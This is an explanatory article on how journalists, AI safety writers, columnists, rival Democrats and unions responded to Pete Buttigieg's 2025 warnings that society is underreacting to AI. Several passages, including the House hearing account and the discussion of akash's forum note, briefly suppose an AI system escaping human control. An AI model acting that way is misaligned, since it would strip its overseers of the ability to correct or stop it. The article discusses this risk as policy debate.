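# Reactions to Pete Buttigieg's 2025 warnings about AI

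## What did Buttigieg warn about in 2025?

Pete Buttigieg is a Democratic politician who served two terms as mayor of South Bend, Indiana, ran for president in 2020 and was US secretary of transportation from 2021 to 2025. His warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) drew attention because he might run again in 2028. Emerson College Polling's *68% of Voters Think Birthright Citizenship Should Continue*, a national survey of June 24–25, 2025, put him first among possible Democratic candidates, with 16% to Kamala Harris's 13%.

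In the summer of 2025, Buttigieg argued twice, at some length, that American society, and politics in particular, was doing far too little to prepare for AI (the underreaction claim). He first did so in a June 24 essay that covers nearly every part of life but has no figures on jobs. In a July 28 radio interview, he focused on work and gave a number.

Buttigieg had already touched on AI in May 2025, when he joked on MSNBC about Education Secretary Linda McMahon, who had repeatedly called it "A1" at an education conference in San Diego that April. He said he loved A1 steak sauce, but that AI was one of the most important things facing humanity. Mediaite collected his remarks in *Pete Buttigieg Roasts Trump Education Secretary’s AI-‘A1’ Confusion*. The joke was about the competence of Donald Trump's cabinet, and Buttigieg did not discuss how AI would affect people.

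### The essay of June 24

Buttigieg gave his fuller warning in *We Are Still Underreacting on AI* (2025), a short piece for his online newsletter. He wrote that he had spent some weeks studying the technology and the people building it, and had concluded that the country was "profoundly underreacting" despite the press attention. He criticized society in general and people in politics and policy in particular, and he named his own party.

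Buttigieg's largest claim was that AI would change what it is like to be human as much as the Enlightenment or the Industrial Revolution had, and much faster. Researchers use the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The term describes AI's effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Systems well short of AGI might transform an economy by doing a few very common kinds of work cheaply, and AGI might exist for years before offices, schools and laws changed much. Buttigieg used neither term, and his argument did not depend on AGI, so showing that AGI is far off is not enough to answer it.

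He was less consistent about timing. He wrote that some of the opportunities and challenges were "likely to materialize in the next three to five years", which means between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A few visible changes by 2030 would make that true. In the same paragraph, he made a far bolder forecast, without "some" or "likely", that each facet of life will become very different in less than the four years an American student needs to finish high school. He gave no evidence for either forecast, such as a study, a named expert or a trend in what AI systems could do.

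In a single clause, Buttigieg called the "physically dangerous or potentially nefarious effects" of AI "obviously enormous" and said that managing them would take great effort and wisdom. He did not name any of these effects. His phrase could cover both ordinary fraud and catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or its own behavior. He then turned to the questions he thought were getting too little attention: who would be rich or poor, who would have work, how much power citizens would hold, and whether people would feel that they belonged anywhere. He said that AI would affect all of these but did not say how.

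Buttigieg asked readers to think of AI less as a technology issue and more as a part of everyday life that would affect them as parents, employees, students and consumers. He held that no technology is good or bad on its own, and that what matters is how people use it, whom it helps or hurts and who gets to decide. He concluded that the country would need as much political and economic imagination as it had needed for the Great Depression, the Second World War, electricity or the internet, and that managing the changes might soon become the first task of any president.

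Buttigieg argued, roughly, that AI will change daily life quickly and nobody will prevent it, but that whether people end up better or worse off depends on political choices, so politicians should hurry. The argument relies heavily on the claim that nobody will prevent the change, which he supported only by asserting that AI "is developing swiftly no matter what." He said that being for or against AI is beside the point, which follows if that claim is right. But if governments could slow or restrict development, whether to do so is one of the political choices he was asking for, and he ruled it out from the start.

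He also wrote that neither the president nor the opposition had made clear what their AI policies were. This was only partly fair to the Trump administration. A week later, the law firm Mintz described the administration's plans in *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*. Trump had rescinded a Biden order in January that made companies share safety test results with the government, and his staff were preparing orders to speed up power supply and data center construction. An "AI Action Plan" followed on July 23. The criticism holds up better on jobs. Mintz noted that when Trump was asked how he would offset job losses from AI, he talked about attracting more companies to the United States.

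Buttigieg had no plan of his own for addressing this, but he promised to say much more in the coming months and to help develop a response.

### The fight over state AI laws

While Buttigieg was writing, Congress was considering a moratorium that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Republicans had put it into Trump's budget bill, and the House of Representatives had already passed it, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Under the Senate version, states that enforced such laws would have risked losing federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Tennessee, for instance, might have had to stop enforcing its rules on AI-generated deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings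 of real people.

Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios among the moratorium's backers, and describes the measure as the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. State legislators from across the country, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some kinds of law. The deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 on July 1.

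The vote is mixed evidence for the underreaction claim. Senators of both parties had plainly noticed AI, and The Markup reported that the Republican dissenters objected partly because of a danger to jobs. But the Senate only refused to block the states. It created no federal rule and no help for anyone who might lose work. Buttigieg did not mention the moratorium in his essay, although the vote was a week away.

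By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another bill to include preemption of state AI laws in, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a three-year version, which Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### The NPR interview of July 28

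Steve Inskeep, a host of the public radio program *Morning Edition*, interviewed Buttigieg mainly about the future of the Democratic Party, and AI came up as part of that. Buttigieg said Democrats were tempted to fight the last war, even though the country had already changed a great deal in six months and AI was about to change it further. He granted that there was "a lot of hype" about AI but stood by his claim of underreaction. Inskeep published the exchange in writing in *Pete Buttigieg has a warning about AI*, where he described this part of the interview as "less noticed". NPR also seems to have considered it minor. *Pete Buttigieg warns Democrats can't go back to status quo* lists the failings of the old status quo, the Jeffrey Epstein files, the politics of fear, and Buttigieg's beard as the four key points.

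When Inskeep asked what the danger was, Buttigieg acknowledged the "apocalyptic scenarios" people already discussed, then said the economic effects could be the most disruptive soonest. He said half of entry-level jobs "might not be there" in three or four years, rather than thirty or forty. The proportion is similar to one in a forecast about entry-level office jobs that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made that May.

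Buttigieg warned that half of entry-level jobs might disappear, but the two published transcripts differ on which jobs he meant. In the version that Inskeep edited for length and clarity, "We're talking about whole categories of jobs" is a complete sentence, and the forecast follows in a new one that seems to cover all entry-level work. NPR replayed the clip a week later, and that transcript, *An AI expert on the future of our workforce* (2025), has him speaking of whole categories of jobs "where" half of the entry-level positions might go. On that wording, he was talking only about certain occupations, which is a much smaller claim. NPR cautions that its transcripts are produced in a rush, but the narrower reading is probably right, because "where" is more likely to have been cut in editing than added by mistake in transcription.

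He compared the prospect to the loss of many auto industry jobs to trade and automation in the 1990s, which he saw as a child in the industrial Midwest. He said AI would be like that, "but ten times, maybe 100 times more disruptive", because it would spread more widely and move faster. A range that wide is a figure of speech, not an estimate. At least in Inskeep's text, he said the comparison would apply if the losses happened "as quickly as it might happen". The clip in NPR's August broadcast lacks those words, so listeners heard the prediction without that condition.

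Asked what to do, Buttigieg first said, "I don't think there's such a thing as stopping it." He explained that people were developing AI in China and many other places besides the United States, which is more of a reason than he had given in the essay. This supports the view that an American halt would not end AI development worldwide. He did not address whether governments could slow development or agree on limits.

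Inskeep also asked about regulation, and mentioned that the states were already attempting it. In reply, Buttigieg distinguished AI safety from displacement, the loss of jobs because AI does the work. This distinction matters most for how people later judged him. He said safety regulation is important, but a country that did nothing else would miss displacement, which is "not a question of how you regulate a piece of technology" but of whether people can still thrive in an economy going through such disruption. A law that made every AI system accurate, secure and honest could even add to displacement, because an accounting firm could then rely on AI with more confidence and would have less reason to hire trainees.

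Buttigieg said that with the right choices, AI "could theoretically" bring a shorter workweek and more money for everyone. He added that Americans had heard that promise before and had often got the opposite. He thought it "entirely possible" that AI would instead concentrate wealth and power in even fewer hands, at a time when inequality was already at crisis level. He did not specify the right choices, and he offered policy ideas only later.

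### After July

The essay had promised more on AI "in the months ahead". In September, the technology journalist Kara Swisher interviewed Buttigieg for about an hour and a half before an audience at the University of Michigan. He brought up AI once, some 87 minutes in. In the transcript, Ford School's *Pete Buttigieg & Kara Swisher* (2025), he imagines future generations looking back on a decade in which social media and AI shook "the foundations of knowledge and access to the truth". He had not raised this worry about information in June or July. He discussed rules for technology companies in relation to social media, suggesting limits on young users, legal liability and clearer labels. To explain why young voters had lost faith in the system, he pointed to housing costs and their poor odds of out-earning their parents, and did not mention AI.

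Swisher never asked Buttigieg about AI, so the interview doesn't show that he had lost interest in it. They met a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, which took up much of the conversation. In September 2026, in a clip posted by Rupar (2026), Buttigieg said it was "deeply dangerous" for Congress to do nothing while AI moved quickly. By then he was also more likely to run for president. When asked in Iowa that July whether he would rule out a run in 2028, he answered "Nope", as Grinstein reported in *Pete Buttigieg keeps 2028 White House bid on the table* (2026).

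### The claims to keep apart

People who responded to Buttigieg were often responding to different things he had said. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others:

- American society, and politics above all, is doing far too little to prepare for AI.
- AI will change life as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and some of this is likely within three to five years.
- Half of entry-level jobs, at least in some occupations, might disappear within three or four years.
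- Nobody can stop the development of AI.
- Safety regulation is important but does not deal with displacement, which needs its own answers.
- Neither Trump nor the Democrats had a clear AI policy in mid-2025.

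## Why did some journalists and AI safety writers welcome the warnings?

In the months after Buttigieg's warnings, four people wrote that they welcomed the warnings or thought they deserved more attention. They were Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter *Transformer*; an Effective Altruism Forum user who posts as akash; Inskeep, who had conducted the NPR interview; and Gregory Warner, a former NPR correspondent. Only Hashim was an AI safety writer, meaning someone who writes regularly about preventing catastrophic risk from AI. The four cared more about a possible president taking the subject seriously than about whether his forecasts were correct, which none of them tried to show. Each tended to stress the part of his message closest to their own concerns.

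### A sign that Washington was waking up

In Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, published the same week as Buttigieg's essay, Hashim listed the essay among several signs that politicians had begun to take AGI and its risks seriously. His main evidence was a House hearing on June 25, the day after the essay came out. Hashim granted that the hearing, transcribed in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025), focused on beating China. But members also asked about losing control of AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of its systems and so create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty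 Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

These lawmakers were far more specific about catastrophic risk than Buttigieg, but Hashim's summary made his position sound closer to theirs than it was. Hashim quoted his words about "physically dangerous or potentially nefarious effects" first and then mentioned wealth, jobs and democracy. Buttigieg had emphasized those three subjects more than the dangerous effects, and he never used the term AGI, which was in Hashim's headline.

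Hashim recalled that Washington had seemed to wake up to AI once before, in the spring of 2023. He thought this time felt "more grounded, more action-oriented, and more durable", but allowed that this might be wishful thinking because Congress seemed ready to pass the moratorium on state AI laws. Within days, the moratorium failed, and Hashim admitted in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* that he had slightly embarrassed himself. He had written on the Monday that the AI safety ecosystem "keeps losing every single major policy fight", less than 24 hours before Senator Blackburn's decision to abandon her compromise and the moratorium's defeat.

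The House committee's next step gave a better reason to doubt Hashim's impression that the new interest was more action-oriented. After the hearing, the committee sent the commerce secretary recommendations on chip exports, overseas data centers and keeping the most advanced American models under US jurisdiction. The recommendations left out everything that members had said about loss of control and catastrophic risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI safety writer who publishes long weekly surveys of AI news, had also found the hearing hopeful. He went through the recommendations in *AI #123* and regretted the omission, though he had expected it. He didn't mention Buttigieg in that post, and no regular AI safety writer other than Hashim seems to have responded to the warnings directly that summer.

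### The comparison with Chris Murphy

Hashim also thought Buttigieg's essay echoed one that Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, had published the week before. Both men were possible candidates for 2028, wrote on Substack, and expected AI to upend work and much else.

But Senator Chris Murphy blamed the AI companies. According to Axios (2025), he described the idea that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China as a "fraud" by companies that just wanted to make a profit. His office explained in a press release headed "Unregulated AI Will Destroy Our Economy and Culture" that he wanted strong government intervention so that citizens, not corporate interests, would manage the change. Buttigieg's essay blamed no company and proposed no particular intervention, so a reader who had liked Murphy's essay for its attack on the AI companies would have found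 nothing similar in it. Murphy also wanted to stop companies from using China as an excuse to avoid regulation, whereas Buttigieg, in his July interview, gave Chinese development as a reason that nobody could stop AI. Buttigieg did support safety regulation, however, so he was not making the argument that Murphy attacked.

Axios noted that Murphy's position had become less popular in Washington, which suggests that he was taking some political risk. By late August, though, he was describing AI as an opportunity for his party, telling Perrigo (2025) in *TIME100 AI 2025* that whichever party took the threat to jobs more seriously would benefit politically. Murphy may well have been sincere, and he had spent time with AI executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI. But a warning that also benefits a politician is weaker evidence of what that politician privately believes, and the same is true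 of Buttigieg's warnings.

### The "less noticed" part of the interview

Inskeep wrote about AI separately after listeners had focused mostly on what Buttigieg said about Jeffrey Epstein, transgender children in sports and other contentious subjects. He thought the warning deserved more attention because of lawmakers' record on AI. He recalled that when AI became a major public topic in 2022, many lawmakers called it the most important issue of their lifetimes and said policy was urgently needed. Since then, he wrote, they had done little and had almost barred the states from acting on AI for ten years.

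Of the four, Inskeep gave the best support for the underreaction claim, because he compared what politicians had promised with what they had done. His comparison applies more to Congress than to the government as a whole, because President Biden had issued an order on safety tests, which Trump rescinded.

Inskeep's interpretation went further than Buttigieg's words. He wrote that Buttigieg worried about a power "beyond the ability of democratic government to contend with". In the passage Inskeep quoted as evidence, Buttigieg said that AI would create new challenges that the next generation of American leaders would have to contend with, and that even Trump's concentrated power could not answer "on today's terms". Buttigieg was criticizing Trump's style of government. He was also asking democratic politicians to prepare, which would make little sense if he thought they could not meet the challenges.

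Warner read Inskeep's post while working on *The Last Invention*, a podcast series about AI. He wrote in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction to one episode, that the post had "heartened" him. He had found it hard to report on something so speculative. The work made him feel "half-crazy" at times, and he wanted to treat people's fears as credible without seeming credulous himself. It helped to see a colleague he admired take a well-known politician's warning seriously. The two had worked together at NPR, so Warner's praise isn't fully independent.

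Warner asked how people could hear such a warning and decide that the big news was Buttigieg's opinion on Epstein. He blamed the human brain and "our own boundless capacity to ignore". As an earlier example, he cited Elon Musk, who in 2017 told a room full of US governors that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and begged them to regulate it.

The warning may have received little coverage in the summer of 2025 for more ordinary reasons. NPR left AI out of the four key points it published from the interview, so many people who read about the conversation never came across the warning. The Epstein files were also a major political dispute that July, while Buttigieg's forecast about jobs was close to the one Amodei had made in May. Editors tend to prefer a new remark on a current scandal to a familiar prediction, whatever they think of AI. NPR did return to the AI clip a week later,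 when it asked a workforce expert about the forecast.

By September 2026, Buttigieg's June essay had about 5,700 likes and 1,100 comments on Substack. These numbers measure his following and are almost no evidence of expert opinion, since people who read a politician's newsletter mostly favor the politician already, and anyone can like a post without knowing much about AI. One commenter praised his intelligence and asked him to think about 2028, without mentioning AI. Another thanked him but wanted to know which dangers were most imminent.

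### Did Buttigieg share AI safety writers' concerns?

The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, many of whom think preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best ways to do that. Soon after the essay came out, akash posted a short note there asking, in effect, whether Buttigieg might be an ally. akash is not a specialist in AI risk, but describes on the forum years of organizing a student effective altruism group in Tucson, Arizona, and identifies as a "long timeline" accelerationist, roughly someone who wants faster technological progress and expects the most powerful AI to take a long time to arrive.

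akash reasoned from two details. Buttigieg expected major changes in the next three to five years, and he wrote of "terrifying challenges". This made akash wonder whether he was "privately sympathetic" to the idea of transformative AI, and if he was, he might also take catastrophic risk "quite seriously". The note was hopeful but hedged throughout. akash thought the question worth asking because Buttigieg, even if he lost in 2028, would probably get a cabinet post and could have a good deal of influence on AI policy.

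akash's point about transformative AI is sound and could have been stronger. Buttigieg publicly compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and said it would move faster, which is very nearly the definition of transformative AI. There is no need to guess at his private sympathies.

The link to concern about catastrophic risk is much weaker, because a person can expect AI to remake the economy and still assume that humans will stay in charge of it. Vice President JD Vance may be an example. A commenter on Herd's *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, wrote that Vance had read *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, and believed AI would be a very big deal, but tended to dismiss safety concerns.

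The phrase "terrifying challenges" doesn't settle the question either, because mass unemployment would be terrifying enough to justify those words. Buttigieg paired the phrase with "enormous opportunities" and said that these matter not only to venture capitalists and the owners of cornfields where data centers will stand. He then listed changes to people's experiences as citizens, consumers, parents, employees and students.

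akash also quoted the passage in which Buttigieg hoped for "prosperity and safety rather than deprivation and danger", and read it as a diplomatic hint. But the same passage contains the idea that AI safety writers would dispute most. Buttigieg held that whether AI does good or harm depends on society and politics more than on the technology itself, and that what matters is how people use it. That view covers misuse well, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus. It has trouble with an AI that escapes human control, because then the harm comes from what the system does by itself, and good intentions among its users would not prevent it. Mowshowitz argues that nobody knows how to make AI that exceeds human abilities reflect human values or stay under human control. If that is right, there is an unsolved technical problem at the center of the subject, and politics can at most buy time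 to solve it or pay for the work.

In the NPR interview a month later, Buttigieg put economic disruption ahead of the "apocalyptic scenarios" because he expected it to come sooner. The remark shows that he wanted politicians to work on disruption first, but not that he dismissed catastrophe, since someone who feared mass layoffs in 2028 and extinction in 2040 could say the same thing.

Buttigieg may have been more worried than he let on. Mowshowitz quotes a story from Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. At a dinner with an elected official, the other guests dared to raise only modest dangers, such as AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he or she was worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. At least one politician, then, is privately more frightened than the people doing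 the lobbying. But Soares did not name the official, and the story is not evidence about Buttigieg in particular. Buttigieg's published statements suggest a firm belief in fast and enormous change, but only a general awareness that AI could be physically dangerous.

AI safety writers could still find much to like in Buttigieg's warnings. He called the dangers "obviously enormous", said the changes would begin during the next president's term and that managing them might become a president's most important job, and told NPR that safety regulation was important. A politician who accepts all this is closer to their views than one who thinks of AI as another consumer gadget.

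Buttigieg's view that AI development can't be stopped would disappoint such a writer most. Herd's post argues generally about the next president and does not respond to Buttigieg, but it shows how much depends on this point. Herd wants voters to choose someone who shares safety concerns because a president "could easily slow development and force safety measures", and because a negotiated slowdown with China seems "quite plausible". "Easily" is too confident, since a president who tried it would face the courts and a very rich industry. But Buttigieg moved on to displacement without weighing a slowdown. He rejected only a complete stop, which is easier to reject.

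Herd also expects every candidate to sound cautious about AI by the 2028 general election, when doing so will carry no political risk, and therefore thinks voters must test their sincerity earlier, in the primaries. On that reasoning, Buttigieg deserves some credit for speaking up in 2025, though statements alone are still weak evidence of sincerity. The commenter who discussed Vance also rated the leading Democrats, largely on what they had done or demanded. Senator Jon Ossoff had pressed a White House official to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, to prevent people from using AI to help build a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed one AI safety bill and signed a weaker one, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Buttigieg had offered nothing as specific in the summer of 2025.

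## Did the warnings lack policy substance?

In his June 2025 essay, Buttigieg complained that neither the president nor the opposition had made their AI policies clear, but he offered no policy himself. He did not name a law for Congress to pass, an agency to take charge, or any help for people who lost their jobs. He compared the task to handling the Great Depression, but people remember the politicians of the 1930s for particular things they created, such as Social Security. Every politician would like AI to bring prosperity instead of deprivation, so a voter could not have used the essay to predict what Buttigieg would do as president.

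Buttigieg's own record made his complaint slightly awkward. He served in President Biden's cabinet until January 2025, and Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook*, published that September, notes that Democrats did little to put guardrails on AI while they controlled Congress. But as transportation secretary he could not pass laws, and he had included his own party in the criticism.

Hardly anyone seems to have made this objection to Buttigieg directly. The closest anyone came in 2025 was a comment that a reader, LaTosha Brown, left under his essay the day it came out. Brown thanked him, expressed amazement at some of AI's possibilities, and asked which danger was the most imminent and what citizens could do to reduce the harm, particularly in marginalized communities. The essay doesn't answer these questions. People who worry that hiring software will reject them unfairly need a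 different law from people who worry that the local call center will close, and Buttigieg had not said which of these problems he meant to tackle first.

### A columnist's answer

The political columnist Matt K. Lewis also responded to the essay in *AI will be more disruptive than covid*, published in the *Los Angeles Times* that August. He quoted its line about the missing AI policies and agreed that Buttigieg was "not wrong about the bipartisan lack of preparation." Lewis was mostly interested in who would benefit politically. He thought the pandemic, not a clever Democratic strategy, had defeated Trump in 2020, and that AI might do the same to whichever party held power when it upended millions of lives. But he warned Democrats that big shocks can also bring populist demagogues to power.

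Lewis offered the kind of specific proposals that Buttigieg had left out, though he did not criticize Buttigieg for being vague. He wanted the government to create useful work for people who lost their jobs. His examples included one teacher for every five students, a national corps of nurses and physical therapists to visit isolated older people, and teams of young people to help retirees with their phones and computers. He also wanted to expand union apprenticeships and have the government pay for college or job training for people who first spent a year or two in national service. He suggested that people without work might receive 90% of their old salary for a fixed period during the transition.

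Lewis gave no costs, and some of these ideas would be extremely expensive. One teacher for every five students would roughly triple the number of teachers in public schools. He also granted that his whole argument depended on AI being as disruptive as many people expected, which he called "a huge caveat." Even so, his ideas were specific enough that readers could object to them, estimate their cost or ask a candidate to adopt them. An opinion column has room for a few concrete proposals, so length alone does not explain why Buttigieg's essay had none.

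### The case for warning first

Buttigieg meant the essay to put AI on the political agenda, and he promised to say more later. A politician who thinks his colleagues have overlooked a problem can reasonably start by describing it, because few of them will read a detailed plan for something they do not yet worry about. Buttigieg had also been studying the subject closely for only a few weeks, and a plan written that quickly might well have been bad.

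Buttigieg was also out of office, so he could not introduce a bill or direct a department to draft rules. Beeton (2026), in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, similarly notes that he lacks the platform for announcing policy that governors and members of Congress have. This is a fair excuse for not enacting policy but a weaker one for not proposing it, since a former official can publish a plan whenever he likes and has fewer colleagues to placate.

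The excuse that he was only raising the alarm also gets weaker with time, particularly given his own forecast of three to five years. By mid-September 2026, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of that period had passed.

### A dividend instead of a basic income

Buttigieg gave his clearest idea about displacement in an interview with Anand Giridharadas, a journalist who writes about inequality. The available account is a short, undated Substack post, *AI will trigger ‘most profound restructuring of labor and capital’*, which summarizes the exchange, so Buttigieg's actual answer may have been longer or more qualified. According to the post, he expected AI to change the relationship between labor and capital more than anything had since the 17th century. When Giridharadas asked whether he favored a universal basic income, Buttigieg said he was more interested in paying people dividends from the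 value of technologies that American taxpayers had invested in, such as AI and the internet.

A universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. The government sets the amount, usually with living costs in mind, and generally funds it through taxes. A dividend is a share of the earnings from something the public owns. Alaska has paid its residents one since 1982 from a fund built with the state's oil revenue, and the amount changes from year to year.

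The difference matters if AI makes companies much richer while they employ fewer people. A dividend would then grow with profits, without Congress voting for an increase. Voters might also defend it more fiercely, because they would receive it as owners rather than as people in need. But a dividend is not tied to the cost of living, and it would shrink if AI companies had a bad year, even if the people who had lost their jobs were still out of work.

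A dividend would also be very expensive. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $8.5 trillion, about ten times OpenAI's valuation in the spring of 2026, which Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported as $852 billion. That $1,000 is a small fraction of an entry-level salary, so unless AI became vastly more profitable than it was in 2026, a dividend would supplement people's wages but could not replace them.

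Buttigieg would also have to explain how the public would come to own its share. He had a reasonable case that the public deserved one. In a 2025 *Q&A* with the Ford School of Public Policy, he argued that government should support basic research and then let the market "run with it within safe guardrails", and he pointed out that the first automated vehicles came from a challenge set by the Defense Department's research agency. But funding early research does not normally give taxpayers shares in the companies that later profit from it. The government could demand shares in return for future help. It could instead tax AI companies and distribute the money, but that dividend would be hard to distinguish from a small basic income.

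Other people were looking for alternatives to a basic income around this time. *Why UBI won't save us from AI* is the transcript of an October 2025 panel that discussed the practical limits of a basic income, as well as "predistribution". Predistribution broadly means changing who earns or owns what, so that the government has less to redistribute afterward. A dividend from publicly owned shares would fit that description.

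Lewis had also used the word "dividend", but his 90% benefit would go only to people who had lost their jobs. He called it a dividend on the value they had helped create through their taxes, which built the internet, and their data. A laid-off paralegal would get far more from it than from an equal share of a national fund, which would pay the same amount to a surgeon whose job was safe. Lewis also thought that no check would be enough, because people want dignity, purpose and a reason to get up in the morning. Buttigieg had raised a similar concern when he listed isolation and belonging among the neglected questions about AI, and a dividend does little about either.

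### Two more specific proposals

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and another possible candidate for 2028, published a plan called "AI for America" in September 2025. Its main idea was an AI Horizon Fund. According to Axios, technology companies would pay into the fund, which would support union-led apprenticeships and coordinate state and federal worker training. Kelly said the biggest task was planning how to retrain people for other jobs, and that he did not want to find ten million people out of work without a good option.

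Kelly had specified who would pay and roughly what the money would buy, which is more detail than the account of Buttigieg's dividend gives. But he told Axios he had no immediate plans to introduce legislation, and Axios observed that Democrats in general had not worked out the details of their ideas for displaced workers. If AI moves as fast as Buttigieg expected, the jobs that people retrain for might also disappear.

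The data center moratorium went further, at least on paper. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for one in December 2025, and in the spring of 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York released a bill that would ban building AI data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share out its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity prices. The bill would also impose broad export controls to discourage companies from moving AI development to countries with weaker rules. Unlike a dividend or a training fund, it would give the industry a strong reason to want those laws, because companies could not build new AI data centers until Congress passed them.

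Hashim, who had welcomed Buttigieg's much vaguer essay a year earlier, complained in Transformer that the bill never defined "safe" or "effective" and did not discuss how to reach an international treaty. He gave it virtually no chance of becoming law. He was right that the conditions were vague, and the bill, though drastic, left the hardest questions open.

Yet a flawed proposal can still influence the debate, because other politicians have to say whether they support it. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, published in August 2026, reports that most Democrats asked about Sanders's moratorium at first rejected it. By that August, New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers, and candidates of both parties, including the Republican nominee for senator in Michigan, were calling for pauses in their own states. Public anger over data centers explains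 much of this, and a Fox News poll found that 70% of voters opposed having one built in their community. But Sanders had given angry voters a specific demand to support, which Buttigieg's essay had not done.

### The choice that Buttigieg set aside

In the essay, Buttigieg predicted that the coming policy battles would not be over whether to be for or against AI. Within six months, his party was having something close to that battle. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*, from December 2025, describes one group of Democrats who wanted to embrace AI to beat China and win data center jobs, and another who wanted to slow down and regulate. Governors Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan were in the first group. Whitmer boasted of an OpenAI project that she expected to bring 2,500 union construction jobs and more than 450 permanent on-site jobs. Ocasio-Cortez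 and Representative Ro Khanna of California were much more critical of the AI companies.

Axios did not mention Buttigieg, and his warnings do not place him clearly on either side. He shared the critics' worry about jobs and concentrated wealth, but he also thought that nobody could stop AI. A Democrat who believed both might welcome a data center for its tax revenue or oppose it to protect office workers. Buttigieg could say that the real issue was how people use AI, but a governor has to approve or reject a data center's construction permit.

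### What did unions want?

Labor unions were similarly divided. The president of the Laborers' International Union told Axios that data centers were coming and that union members should build them. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, wanted a human operator in every self-driving truck. Buttigieg's former department is partly responsible for that question, so it would be a natural issue on which to say how far he would go to protect jobs from automation.

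The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, took up AI at its national convention in Minneapolis in June 2026. According to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, leaders of its 65 member unions called on politicians to regulate AI heavily. They objected to employee-monitoring software, discriminatory algorithms, and digital replicas, among other things. According to a resolution, elected leaders could stand with technology companies' drive for profit or with working people, but not both. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, said elected officials had shown "a dearth of leadership" in putting workers at the center.

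No labor advocate seems to have responded to Buttigieg's warnings by name, at the AFL-CIO's convention in Minneapolis or elsewhere. The AFL-CIO did not invite possible candidates to the convention, and Axios reports a union leader criticizing only one of them, Governor Newsom of California. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, said that Newsom's recent order on AI "says the right things, but it's just more research", when workers needed action. Her complaint would apply even more strongly to Buttigieg's 2025 warnings, since Newsom had at least issued an order.

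The unions and Buttigieg agreed on some of what had gone wrong before. The president of National Nurses United told the convention that workers had long heard that technology would make their lives easier, and that the promise had "rung hollow." Buttigieg had said much the same to NPR about shorter workweeks. But their remedies differ. Many of the unions' demands concern how a company decides to use AI, while a dividend would pay people after that decision. A nurse who objects to software that watches her at work would receive money, but the software would remain. Kelly's fund, with its union-led apprenticeships, is closer to what unions usually ask for.

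Lynch and other union leaders opposed the data center moratorium because building trades unions saw well-paid work in building the centers. A candidate therefore could not win labor's support just by copying Sanders.

### From silence to federal rules

In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates about Sanders's newest demand, that the heads of AI companies "stop building machines that humans cannot control." It also asked whether they supported a data center moratorium and whether they worried that regulation could cause the United States to lose the AI race. About half, including Buttigieg, Harris and Newsom, did not respond.

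None of the candidates embraced Sanders's pause. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, gave the most useful reply: "A pause is fine — but then what?" Some of the others avoided the question but still took a position on data centers. Kelly's spokesperson said that no community should get one it did not want, and two senators pointed to a bill that would make data centers cover their own energy costs. Buttigieg's office did not respond. A politician's office can ignore a reporter for many reasons, and the pollster Adam Carlson speculated to Axios that the candidates might be waiting for the November midterms. But Buttigieg's silence is harder to excuse, because he had already told NPR that there was no such thing as stopping AI and could have repeated it.

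Buttigieg said considerably more a few weeks later. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. According to Beeton, Buttigieg said on NBC's *Meet the Press* on September 13 that "of course" AI posed a threat to humanity, and he called for federal regulation like that for nuclear energy or aviation. This was a large change in emphasis from 2025, when he had put economic disruption first and referred to physical dangers in a single clause.

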